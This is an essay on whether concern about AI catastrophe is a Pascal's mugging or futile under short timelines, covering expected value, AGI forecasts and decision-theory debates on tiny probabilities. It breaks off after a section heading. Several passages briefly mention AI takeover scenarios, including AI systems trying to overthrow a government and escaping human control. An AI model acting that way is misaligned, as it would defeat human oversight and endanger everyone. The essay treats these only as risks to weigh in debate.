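# Pascal's Mugging, Short Timelines and Whether Worrying About AI Catastrophe Is Futile

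## The two objections and the terms needed to judge them

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent disaster, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers and forecasters think one is likely enough, and near enough, that governments, companies and individuals should be working to prevent it now. Many of their critics doubt that present methods will lead to machines capable of causing one, or that such machines would escape human control. Two other objections concern the logic of acting on the risk at all.

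People who raise the improbability objection hold that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely or, in a more modest version, that any one person is extremely unlikely to prevent it. The case for acting then rests on the size of the stakes alone, since a tiny probability multiplied by billions of lives still looks large. But the same reasoning would have you hand your wallet to a stranger who promises, with no evidence, to repay you with some enormous benefit. However little you believe him, he can raise the promise until the expected benefit exceeds the value of your wallet. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging, and the usual reaction is that anyone who pays has made a mistake. If the case for worrying about AI has the same structure, it should be rejected too.

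The futility argument, by contrast, holds that the catastrophe is so close, or so nearly certain, that nobody can stop it in time. On this view, worrying spoils the months or years that remain, and working to prevent the catastrophe wastes them. People tend to conflate "close" and "certain" in conversation, but they are separate claims. A disaster can be close but avoidable, like a collision with a car drifting across the centre line, or certain but distant, like the death of the sun.

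The two objections depend on opposite facts, so news that strengthens one weakens the other. In November 2026 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with it. Several well-known forecasters then sounded far more alarmed than before, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Such a report makes it harder to dismiss the risk as remote, but it can also lead people to despair. As the evidence worsened, a person could switch from the improbability objection to the futility argument without ever accepting a probability at which effort would make sense. Most people in the field do accept such a probability. Mother Jones reported that the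 prevailing view among them is that extreme risks are probably a few years off and by no means inevitable.

People with the shortest timelines don't generally conclude that effort is pointless either. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He took this as a reason to slow development immediately.

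The improbability objection holds only if the total probability of catastrophe, over every route, is tiny. A low probability for one detailed scenario doesn't establish that. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's forecasts, recalled granting only "some very small probability" that events could go exactly as one famous scenario had them. He was surely right, since any story with dozens of specific turns is improbable. But the chance that a given house burns down on a given Tuesday because of a faulty toaster is also negligible, and nobody would take that as the house's overall fire risk.

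### Expected value, and the difference an action makes

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £500, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of £5, which is the average payout over many such tickets. Decision theorists use expected value to compare options with uncertain outcomes.

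Two probabilities matter when the outcome is a catastrophe. The baseline risk, which people in the field often call p(doom), is the probability that the catastrophe happens if a given person or group does nothing extra. Everyone else still does what they would have done anyway, so the baseline already includes their precautions. Figures quoted as someone's p(doom) often rest on a different assumption. Christiano's estimate of about 50%, for instance, is for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, and he hopes the world will do better.

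The difference-making probability is the amount by which a particular action lowers the probability of catastrophe. Write *p* for the baseline risk, *q* for the risk once someone has taken the action, and *L* for the loss if catastrophe comes. Without the action the expected loss is *p* × *L*; with it, *q* × *L*. Subtract one from the other and the result is (*p* − *q*) × *L*, or in words:

**expected benefit = reduction in probability × loss avoided**

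Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the baseline risk is 10%. A safety programme lowers the risk to 9.9%. Expected deaths fall from 800 million to 792 million, so the programme averts 8 million deaths in expectation. That figure is an average over possible outcomes, and in none of them does the programme save 8 million people. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving all 8 billion, and otherwise it makes no difference to the outcome.

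The result depends on the size of the reduction, not on the baseline risk. A programme that cut the risk from 90% to 89.9% would avert the same 8 million deaths, and so would one that cut it from 1% to 0.9%. The baseline only limits how large the reduction can be. If it were one in a billion, eliminating the risk entirely would avert just 8 deaths in expectation (counting only people now alive), and most health charities could do better. The improbability objection would then succeed, on this count of the stakes. A high baseline does not support the futility argument in the same way, because that argument needs the reduction, *p* − *q*, to be about zero, and a baseline of 90% leaves plenty of room for a reduction.

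The more modest version of the improbability objection concerns each person's share of the programme's effect. If 10,000 people work on the programme and contribute equally, each lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million and averts 800 deaths in expectation. A chance of 1 in 10 million resembles the odds of winning a lottery, even though the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and the programme as a whole has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting it. Someone who calls the work a long shot may mean any of these three probabilities, and the largest is a million times the smallest.

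The inputs to this formula are hard to estimate. Nobody has measured the 0.1 percentage points in the example, and the true figure for a real programme might be a hundred times smaller. It might also be negative, since safety research could raise the risk by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. Even a large positive benefit does not settle what to do, because the same money and effort might achieve more elsewhere. The formula also treats catastrophe as all or nothing and assumes that the action changes only its probability, so it would need another term to account for an action that made the disaster less severe.

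### A timeline is a distribution

The futility argument depends on dates as well as probabilities. A "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, and a "short" timeline puts most of the probability within the next few years. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that could change civilisation dramatically. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord offered some markers: the AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

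Several numbers can summarize such a distribution, and they can be far apart. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival has a 50% chance. A range commonly covers the middle 80% of the probability. AI cannot arrive in the past but may arrive very late, so the distribution usually rises quickly to a peak and then trails off over decades. The peak therefore comes before the median, and the late end of the range is much later than both. Ord's example was Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster famous for early dates. His most likely year at the time was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

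Confusing these numbers has already done some damage. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later, but by then many people had taken the title as a deadline. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 that August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Marcus told his readers they could rest more easily, but in November 2026 Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier again.

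Forecasters also differ over which event they are predicting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi listed several possibilities, including when AI gains a given capability, when that capability first affects the physical world, when AI visibly takes over and when humans go extinct. He also included a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The futility argument depends on that date, but hardly any published forecast estimates it. A post on the newsletter Multiplier argued that the decisions that shape AI's effects fall before, around and after any capability milestone, and that people should think of them as having "a distribution, not a deadline".

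### Where the forecasts stand

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that Kokotajlo directs. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave his median for an "Automated Coder" as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. An AI meets this threshold when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's August update changed little; Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gave the same milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best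 human team in the world working without AI. In a passage that Zvi quoted, they gave a 35–65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi thought their dates were a little too early, and put the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other groups expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with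 a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave 2047. Because these dates assume that the panel does agree, someone who held all the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%. Estimates on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, fall between the two camps. Its long-running question, which Anthony (2020) posed as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had a median of June 2033 in October 2025, with a displayed range from October 2028 to June 2045. A copy kept by Longterm Wiki, dated 15 March 2026, gives an estimate of September 2032. The question's criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, include reliably passing a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose the machine.

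The 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because they use different thresholds. Automating AI research is narrower than beating good professionals at nearly everything, affordably and to the satisfaction of a panel. Timing also explains part of the gap, because the panel answered half a year before METR's report. The panel may also be slow to adjust. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. There are also reasons to doubt the early dates. Mother Jones noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and that OpenAI, which released richer data on its own models, found only a small increase in their rate of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's internal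 data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks and the fast forecasts imply. None of this evidence is strong enough to make either camp's dates unreasonable, so a careful outsider would still spread the probability from next year to past the middle of the century.

In their November forecast, Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development, and they call for such a slowdown. Because the forecast is conditional on no such slowdown, it cannot show that acting is useless. It also does not give a date for catastrophe, which would require the resulting systems to escape control and do irreversible harm.

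Whether either objection succeeds therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is if nobody does anything extra, how much a given action can change that probability, and how much time the action has to take effect. If the programme in the example had a 30% chance of coming too late to help, the expected number of deaths it averts would fall from 8 million to 5.6 million.

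## Pascal's mugging and whether tiny probabilities may be ignored

The improbability objection gets its force from Pascal's mugging. Philosophers have disagreed for almost two decades about why you should refuse the mugger, and each explanation so far has awkward consequences in other cases.

Pascal's mugging comes from Pascal's wager, an argument for religious belief that the mathematician Blaise Pascal made in the seventeenth century. A believer gains eternal happiness if God exists, and loses only some worldly pleasures if God doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief has the higher expected value however small the chance that God exists.

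The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and a jealous one might punish people who worship a rival. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the blog post that gave the finite puzzle its name. If that god has any probability above zero, atheism has an infinite expected value too, and the calculation no longer favours belief. This is true even if the Christian God is likelier than the professor, because a small fraction of infinity is still infinity. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that two options with a chance of infinite reward have equal expected value even when one offers a far better chance of it, so tossing a coin and praying only if it lands heads would be as good as praying.

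### From infinite rewards to finite ones

Yudkowsky's post made the stakes finite. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. The number 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding a third arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

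Even if such a threat is extremely improbable, and more so the bigger it gets, its probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset the growing number of victims. One standard way of making Occam's razor precise is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, so a hypothesis needing 20 more bits is about a million times less likely. A very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, and a slightly longer one can compute the same expression with a fifth arrow. The extra arrow might add a few bits, dividing the probability by ten or a hundred, but it multiplies the number of victims by a factor that nobody could write out. The stranger can therefore always name a threat large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

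The many-gods reply doesn't transfer easily to this case. The stranger might be a prankster who will kill the victims only if you do pay, but the expected losses from paying and refusing are both finite, so they cancel only if they are exactly equal. His saying that he will kill them if you refuse is at least slight evidence that he will. Any difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else you care about. Most people would dismiss the threat anyway. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that would follow the calculation, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory answer.

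The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a fictional Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses. He has a good reason to refuse again when the offer rises to 2,000 times, because he thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would return with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would return with 20,000. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶).

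He has now fixed the odds before hearing the promise. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸), and the expected gain is:

**10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days**

Pascal hands over his wallet because he has already agreed that the value of happy days grows in proportion to their number, without limit, and that he is not averse to risk or delay.

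In a follow-up post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objected that these numbers were too small to pose a serious problem. He would readily put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, and at those odds the mugger's offer is worth less than the day given up for it. In his view, the serious puzzle needs promises that grow by at least two rounds of exponentiation, because ordinary scepticism cannot lower the probability enough to offset them.

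Another philosopher, Dylan Balfour, showed that a mugger can do without magic altogether. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaced the happy days with the future of humanity. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and with a billion people alive at any one time there is room for about 10 quadrillion more lives. A man in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe everyone out. The brewery that makes the beer is also developing the vaccine, he explains, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Would Pascal buy him a pint? Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives one in a million to the claim that his £2 would make the difference. The expected benefit of the pint is therefore:

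**10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives**

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out from some other cause before the billion years are up. This divides the benefit by 100, leaving 0.1 lives. Balfour's mugger converts this into 200 days of life, though by his own figure of 20,000 days per lifetime it should be 2,000. Either amount is a lot to get for £2, and Pascal buys the drink.

Balfour then argues that Pascal faces the same problem outside the pub, because any ordinary act might affect human survival. Suppose he has to choose between two shops. The road to one passes a diplomatic building, so he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty that would reduce the risk of nuclear war. Pascal answers with a story about the other shop, whose fierce orange branding might put some future leader in a rash mood. Perhaps these stories cancel out, and he can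 shop where he likes. The mugger replies that having as many stories about one shop as the other doesn't make the two risks equal, and that even the smallest difference between them is enough to determine which shop he should choose.

If Pascal had no more reason to fear one road than the other, his best estimate of the difference would be zero, however many stories he invented. But evidence is rarely so evenly balanced. Envoys are more common near diplomatic buildings, and with 10 quadrillion lives at stake, changing the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion is worth ten lives in expectation. Someone who maximised expected value would have to guess at remote effects on extinction when choosing groceries and almost everything else, and the mugger warns that these guesses might even make murder seem the better choice.

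### Letting the odds fall as the promise grows

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's obvious mistake is to name a single probability for every possible promise. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who instead puts the chance of actually receiving *x* days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), or about one in a billion for a single day. This chance falls quickly enough as *x* grows that the expected number of days stays below a millionth, whatever the mugger promises.

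The mugger replies that he has a boss. For any promise of *x* days, she has arranged for 2ˣ colleagues to make the same promise silently, which makes the expected value unlimited again. Pascal switches to a formula that falls faster still, but the only reason he can give is that it lets him keep his wallet. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal has to agree.

Hiller and Hasan's own solution adapts the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, replacing the gods with muggers. Some unseen benefactor might reward Pascal just as lavishly for keeping his wallet. The mugger's offer stands out only because somebody has said it aloud. They argue that Pascal may discount it as long as there are many similar, unmentioned rewards that he might receive by refusing. But the possible rewards for paying and for refusing have to balance very exactly. As Yudkowsky argued in *Pascal's Muggle*, even if the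 possibilities were perfectly balanced before the mugger spoke, his words would shift them a little. With large enough stakes, a shift in the billionth decimal place would settle the choice.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more principled reason for the odds to fall. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. If only a handful of a universe's *N* people can decide what happens to the rest, then before looking at any evidence you should put your chance of being in that handful at roughly 1 in *N*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, and it grows in proportion to the stakes, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

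The leverage penalty alone doesn't justify refusing the mugger, however. If the probability is exactly 1 in *N*, paying five dollars to save *N* people saves one life in expectation, so paying would still be worthwhile. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to combine the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity.

He also described how a person who took the penalty literally would respond to evidence. The stranger promises to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰), and you refuse. He then tears open the sky and shows you himself at the controls of the universe, ready to press the button. If your initial odds were 1 in a googolplex, you would need about a googol bits of evidence to take his promise seriously, more than anyone could absorb in a lifetime. You would always find it more likely that your neurons had spontaneously rearranged themselves to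 fake the experience. Yudkowsky called such a person a Pascal's Muggle. The Muggle would also have to reject simple equations that fitted all the data on dark energy if they implied that our descendants could use it to support a googolplex of people.

Yudkowsky found a partial solution. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if he isn't. The odds then rise from 1 in *N* to a billion in *N*, and multiplying by *N* lives gives an expected benefit of a billion lives. You would pay once the sky had opened, and how much you were willing to pay would depend on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. He still disliked paying a man you consider almost certainly a liar. He thought a sane person in that position would go back and ask whether the original odds were wrong. That seems right, but he could not turn it into a precise rule,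 and he left the problem open.

Stakes on the scale of the observable universe don't create this difficulty. Yudkowsky supposed that about 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life might depend on the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. The leverage penalty for being one of them would be about 1 in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that penalty takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person receives through their eyes almost immediately.

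Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took a statistical approach in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. An estimate of how much good an action would do is a measurement with an error, and we should combine it with what we already believed about actions of that kind. The less reliable the estimate, the less it should move us. Take a simple case in which our prior belief is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit of good. If someone then gives us an estimate of *X* with a standard error of *s*, Bayes' theorem yields:

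**adjusted estimate = *X* / (1 + *s*²)**

Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a claim of 10 units with a standard error of 1 shrinks to an estimate of 5. A mugger has nothing to back his claim. If its standard error is therefore as large as the claim itself, a claim of 10 units shrinks to about 0.1 and one of 1,000 units to about 0.001, so promising more lowers the estimated value of his offer.

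Karnofsky's adjustment works only because the bell curve gives extreme values so little probability. An action worth 1,000 units lies 1,000 standard deviations from the centre, where the prior probability is far below 1 in 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so a person who held that prior would be a Muggle about large benefits. A prior with fatter tails gives less protection. If the chance of a benefit larger than *x* falls only in proportion to 1/*x*, the average benefit is already infinite before the mugger says anything. The adjustment is good practice for rough estimates of ordinary size, but it defeats the mugger only for people whose priors already ruled out his offer.

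### Capping value, or ignoring small chances

Pascal could accept the probabilities and deny that value grows without limit. Suppose each extra happy day adds less value than the one before, and no number of them is worth more than a million ordinary days. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best possible offer is then worth a ten-billionth of a day. Decision theorists call a utility function with such a limit "bounded".

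A ceiling on value is fairly plausible for the days in one person's life. It is harder to believe in one for other people's lives, since the billionth person to die in a disaster loses as much as the first. And because a mugger can threaten as well as promise, there would also have to be a floor on how bad outcomes can be. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that there is one, because additional years of bad life don't seem to get less bad.

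They also show that a ceiling distorts choices in which no outcome is improbable. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring you very close to the ceiling, and that you must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the ceiling is low enough, you would have to choose the first gamble, because so close to the ceiling, 70 more orders of magnitude of happiness add less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

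A bounded utility function can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records describe a long and happy history, though there is a small chance that an earlier generation forged them. If the records are true, total value is already near the upper bound and further benefits add almost nothing, but if they are false, further benefits could add much more. So it could be better to do something that helps a few people if the records are false than something that helps everyone if they are true, even though they are probably true.

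A blunter proposal is to ignore very small probabilities altogether. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. Someone who ignored probabilities below one in a trillion would give nothing to either Bostrom's mugger or Balfour's.

Monton's main argument is that we live only once. Maximising expected value works in the long run for someone who can repeat the same gamble many times, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win from a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of success. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts that this argument is somewhat persuasive when people are choosing for themselves. He thinks it is weaker in ethics, because the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take gambles that are unlikely to succeed,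 some will succeed.

Another argument, from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, is that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision. So if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we must also be allowed to ignore those within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin too, which would let us ignore anything below twice the original margin, then three times, and so on until we could ignore everything.

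The threshold also makes the answer depend on how we divide up the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in trillions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and someone who counted each way as a separate outcome would ignore them all and treat the offer as worthless. Risks spread over time raise a similar problem. A roofer who leaves off his harness might run a 1 in 5 million risk of death each time he climbs up. With a threshold of 1 in a million, he could ignore the risk every time, even though it adds up to about 1% over 50,000 climbs.

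Petra Kosonen, among other philosophers, has studied more careful versions of discounting. Beckstead and Thomas constructed one that they call tail discounting. Except to break ties, it ignores any outcome so good that the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and any outcome so bad that the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. It no longer matters how finely anyone describes the possibilities, but there is still an abrupt cutoff at the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, at a probability just below the threshold, is no better than a chance of creating one life at a probability just above it. Long shots above the threshold also still count in full. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 probability of a large enough payoff would outweigh any sure good.

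Tarsney starts from a principle that hardly anyone rejects, that we shouldn't choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. On its own, this principle decides few choices. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, because the sure option has the better chance of saving at least one. But people who care about the total value in the world are deeply uncertain how large that total is, whatever they do. Tarsney shows that with enough of this background uncertainty, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value dominate the safer option.

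Suppose you are unsure of the world's total by tens of billions of lives in either direction, and pick any level the total might reach. Saving one life brings the total to that level only if it was one life short. The gamble brings it there if the total was up to 1,000 lives short and the gamble succeeds, which has a 1% chance. If all those shortfalls are about equally likely, the gamble raises your chance of reaching the level ten times as much as saving one life does. If the uncertainty is wide enough and its tails don't thin out too fast, the gamble gives you the better chance of reaching every level.

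The same reasoning doesn't support the mugger's offer. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of success can't raise your chance of reaching any given level of value by more than 1 in 10¹⁶, however big the prize. The chance that the world is exactly one life short of some middling level is roughly 1 in 10¹¹, so saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching that level by more than the gamble can. The offer therefore doesn't dominate, and you are free to decline it.

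You would be equally free to accept. Tarsney doesn't object to that, because he thinks taking extreme long shots is optional, not irrational. His theory also implies that what you are rationally required to do depends on how uncertain you are about things you can't affect, which he concedes looks implausible at first. Someone more uncertain about the universe than you are could be required to accept longer shots.

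### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas offer a general explanation of why every one of these repairs has a drawback. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering trades on the same terms, each with ten times as many years and a probability 0.1% lower than the last. Within an hour you have made 50,000 trades.

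| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | about 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

You will almost certainly die that night, even though each trade looked excellent when you made it, because it gave you ten times as much life for a barely noticeable increase in risk.

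If you think the last ticket is better than the first, Beckstead and Thomas would call you reckless. You believe that for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff would make the gamble better. Other philosophers call nearly the same view fanaticism. If you would have stopped trading at some point, you are timid, which means you would refuse a slight drop in probability no matter how much the devil added to the payoff. You could also insist that every ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. "Better than" would then not be transitive, and a trader could charge you a little for each of a series of exchanges until you held your original ticket again and had less money.

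The argument doesn't assume that expected value is the right guide, so rejecting expected value doesn't avoid it. People who adopt a bounded utility function or tail discounting count as timid. Beckstead and Thomas challenge timidity, which can sound like ordinary prudence, with another chain of cases. A raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to replace the machine with one that saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise, which is surely an improvement. The next model saves 100,000 lives 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 such upgrades, the machine saves an astronomical number of people 99% of the time and nobody in the remaining 1%.

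The raffle now offers a 9.9% chance of saving that astronomical number instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000. If each upgrade was an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original. A timid person who disagrees has to reject at least one upgrade that would almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst save one fewer.

Recklessness also leads to trouble in the St Petersburg gamble, a much older puzzle. The gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Suppose two sealed envelopes each hold the result of a separate St Petersburg gamble. If you opened one, you would want to swap whatever you found for the other envelope, even though you had no reason to prefer it beforehand.

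Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless view runs into a version of this problem, including views that don't use expected value. A reckless person has to give up one of two principles that seem almost beyond dispute. The first is that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. The second is that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens.

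Recklessness also leads to Pascal's wager. If you would give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently long life, you should like the same chance of an endless life even more, so any probability of an infinite reward beats every finite good. You can't easily avoid recklessness by being unsure which theory is right, either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if you use expected utility to weigh the rival theories, any confidence in a reckless one makes you reckless too.

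### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks that fanaticism, though odd, is the best option left. In his example, a donor with $2,000 could give it to a charity that distributes bednets and be certain to save one person from malaria. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. This donation has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives that could not exist without it. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better, however small the chance, and that the same holds for a large enough finite number of lives.

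He doesn't put much weight on our revulsion at this, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. If people wrongly treat 1% as zero, their feeling that they may ignore a chance of one in a quadrillion is weak evidence that they may.

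Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern events that nobody can change. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case. Suppose that, whatever you do, there is some chance *p* that a distant galaxy contains a certain number of happy people. You can either take a very small chance *q*, a trillion times smaller than *p*, of creating the same number of happy people here, or create a trillion times as many only if the distant people exist. The second option is obviously better, because it offers a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability.

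But across the universe as a whole, the small gamble gives a probability of *p* + *q* that at least the original number of people exist. The large gamble leaves that probability at *p* but vastly increases the population if they do exist. For some values of these numbers, a timid person can't consider the large gamble better, because no increase in population makes up for the loss of *q*. Yet the choice would be easy if the distant galaxy were certainly empty. Wilkinson puts the unaffected people in ancient Egypt, so the right way to give to charity today could depend on how well Egyptians lived thousands of years ago. Wilkinson has since defended this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections from the philosophers Russell and Goodsell. People who reject fanaticism often face a further problem, because they may decline the long shot now while knowing that they would prefer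 it whatever they later learned about the distant past.

The best reply to Wilkinson is that fanaticism has absurd implications of its own, and this reply doesn't depend on intuitions about small probabilities. His case rests partly on principles of consistency, including transitivity and stochastic dominance. Combined with fanaticism, these principles imply that a St Petersburg gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. You would then want to swap any prize you won for another go at the same gamble, which is at least as absurd as letting charitable giving depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson has shown that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse than they look, but fanaticism has comparable problems, and so far neither side has a theory free of them.

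In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that people managed without formal decision theory for almost all of history. He concludes that if the theory produces paradoxes when the values are huge, we can put it aside without being irrational. On that view, Pascal can refuse the mugger without a formula to justify it. But a warning against using the theory when values are huge would also cover decisions about nuclear war, where the stakes are enormous and the probabilities are far higher than one in a quadrillion, and it would be strange to stop weighing risks there.

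The puzzle requires a tiny probability as well as high stakes. If Pascal had good evidence that Bostrom's mugger had a one in ten chance of delivering the promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days, giving up a single day for that chance would plainly be sensible. Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold, or who puts a ceiling on value, could agree with a fanatic about this. Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the name "Pascal's mugging" because people had begun to apply it to any high-stakes charitable appeal. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he wrote that the original wager fails "because of the low probability, not the high stakes".

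## Whether concern about AI catastrophe is a Pascal's mugging

Most critics who call concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's mugging think the catastrophe itself is far too improbable to take seriously. The usual reply is that the probability isn't tiny. Many AI researchers put it at around one in ten, and a patient whose doctor warned of a one in ten chance of death wouldn't dismiss the warning as a Pascal's mugging.

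Researchers do give figures that high, but the figures are less reliable than they look. Even a very high risk would not be enough to show that concern about AI catastrophe isn't a Pascal's mugging.

### What researchers think the risk is

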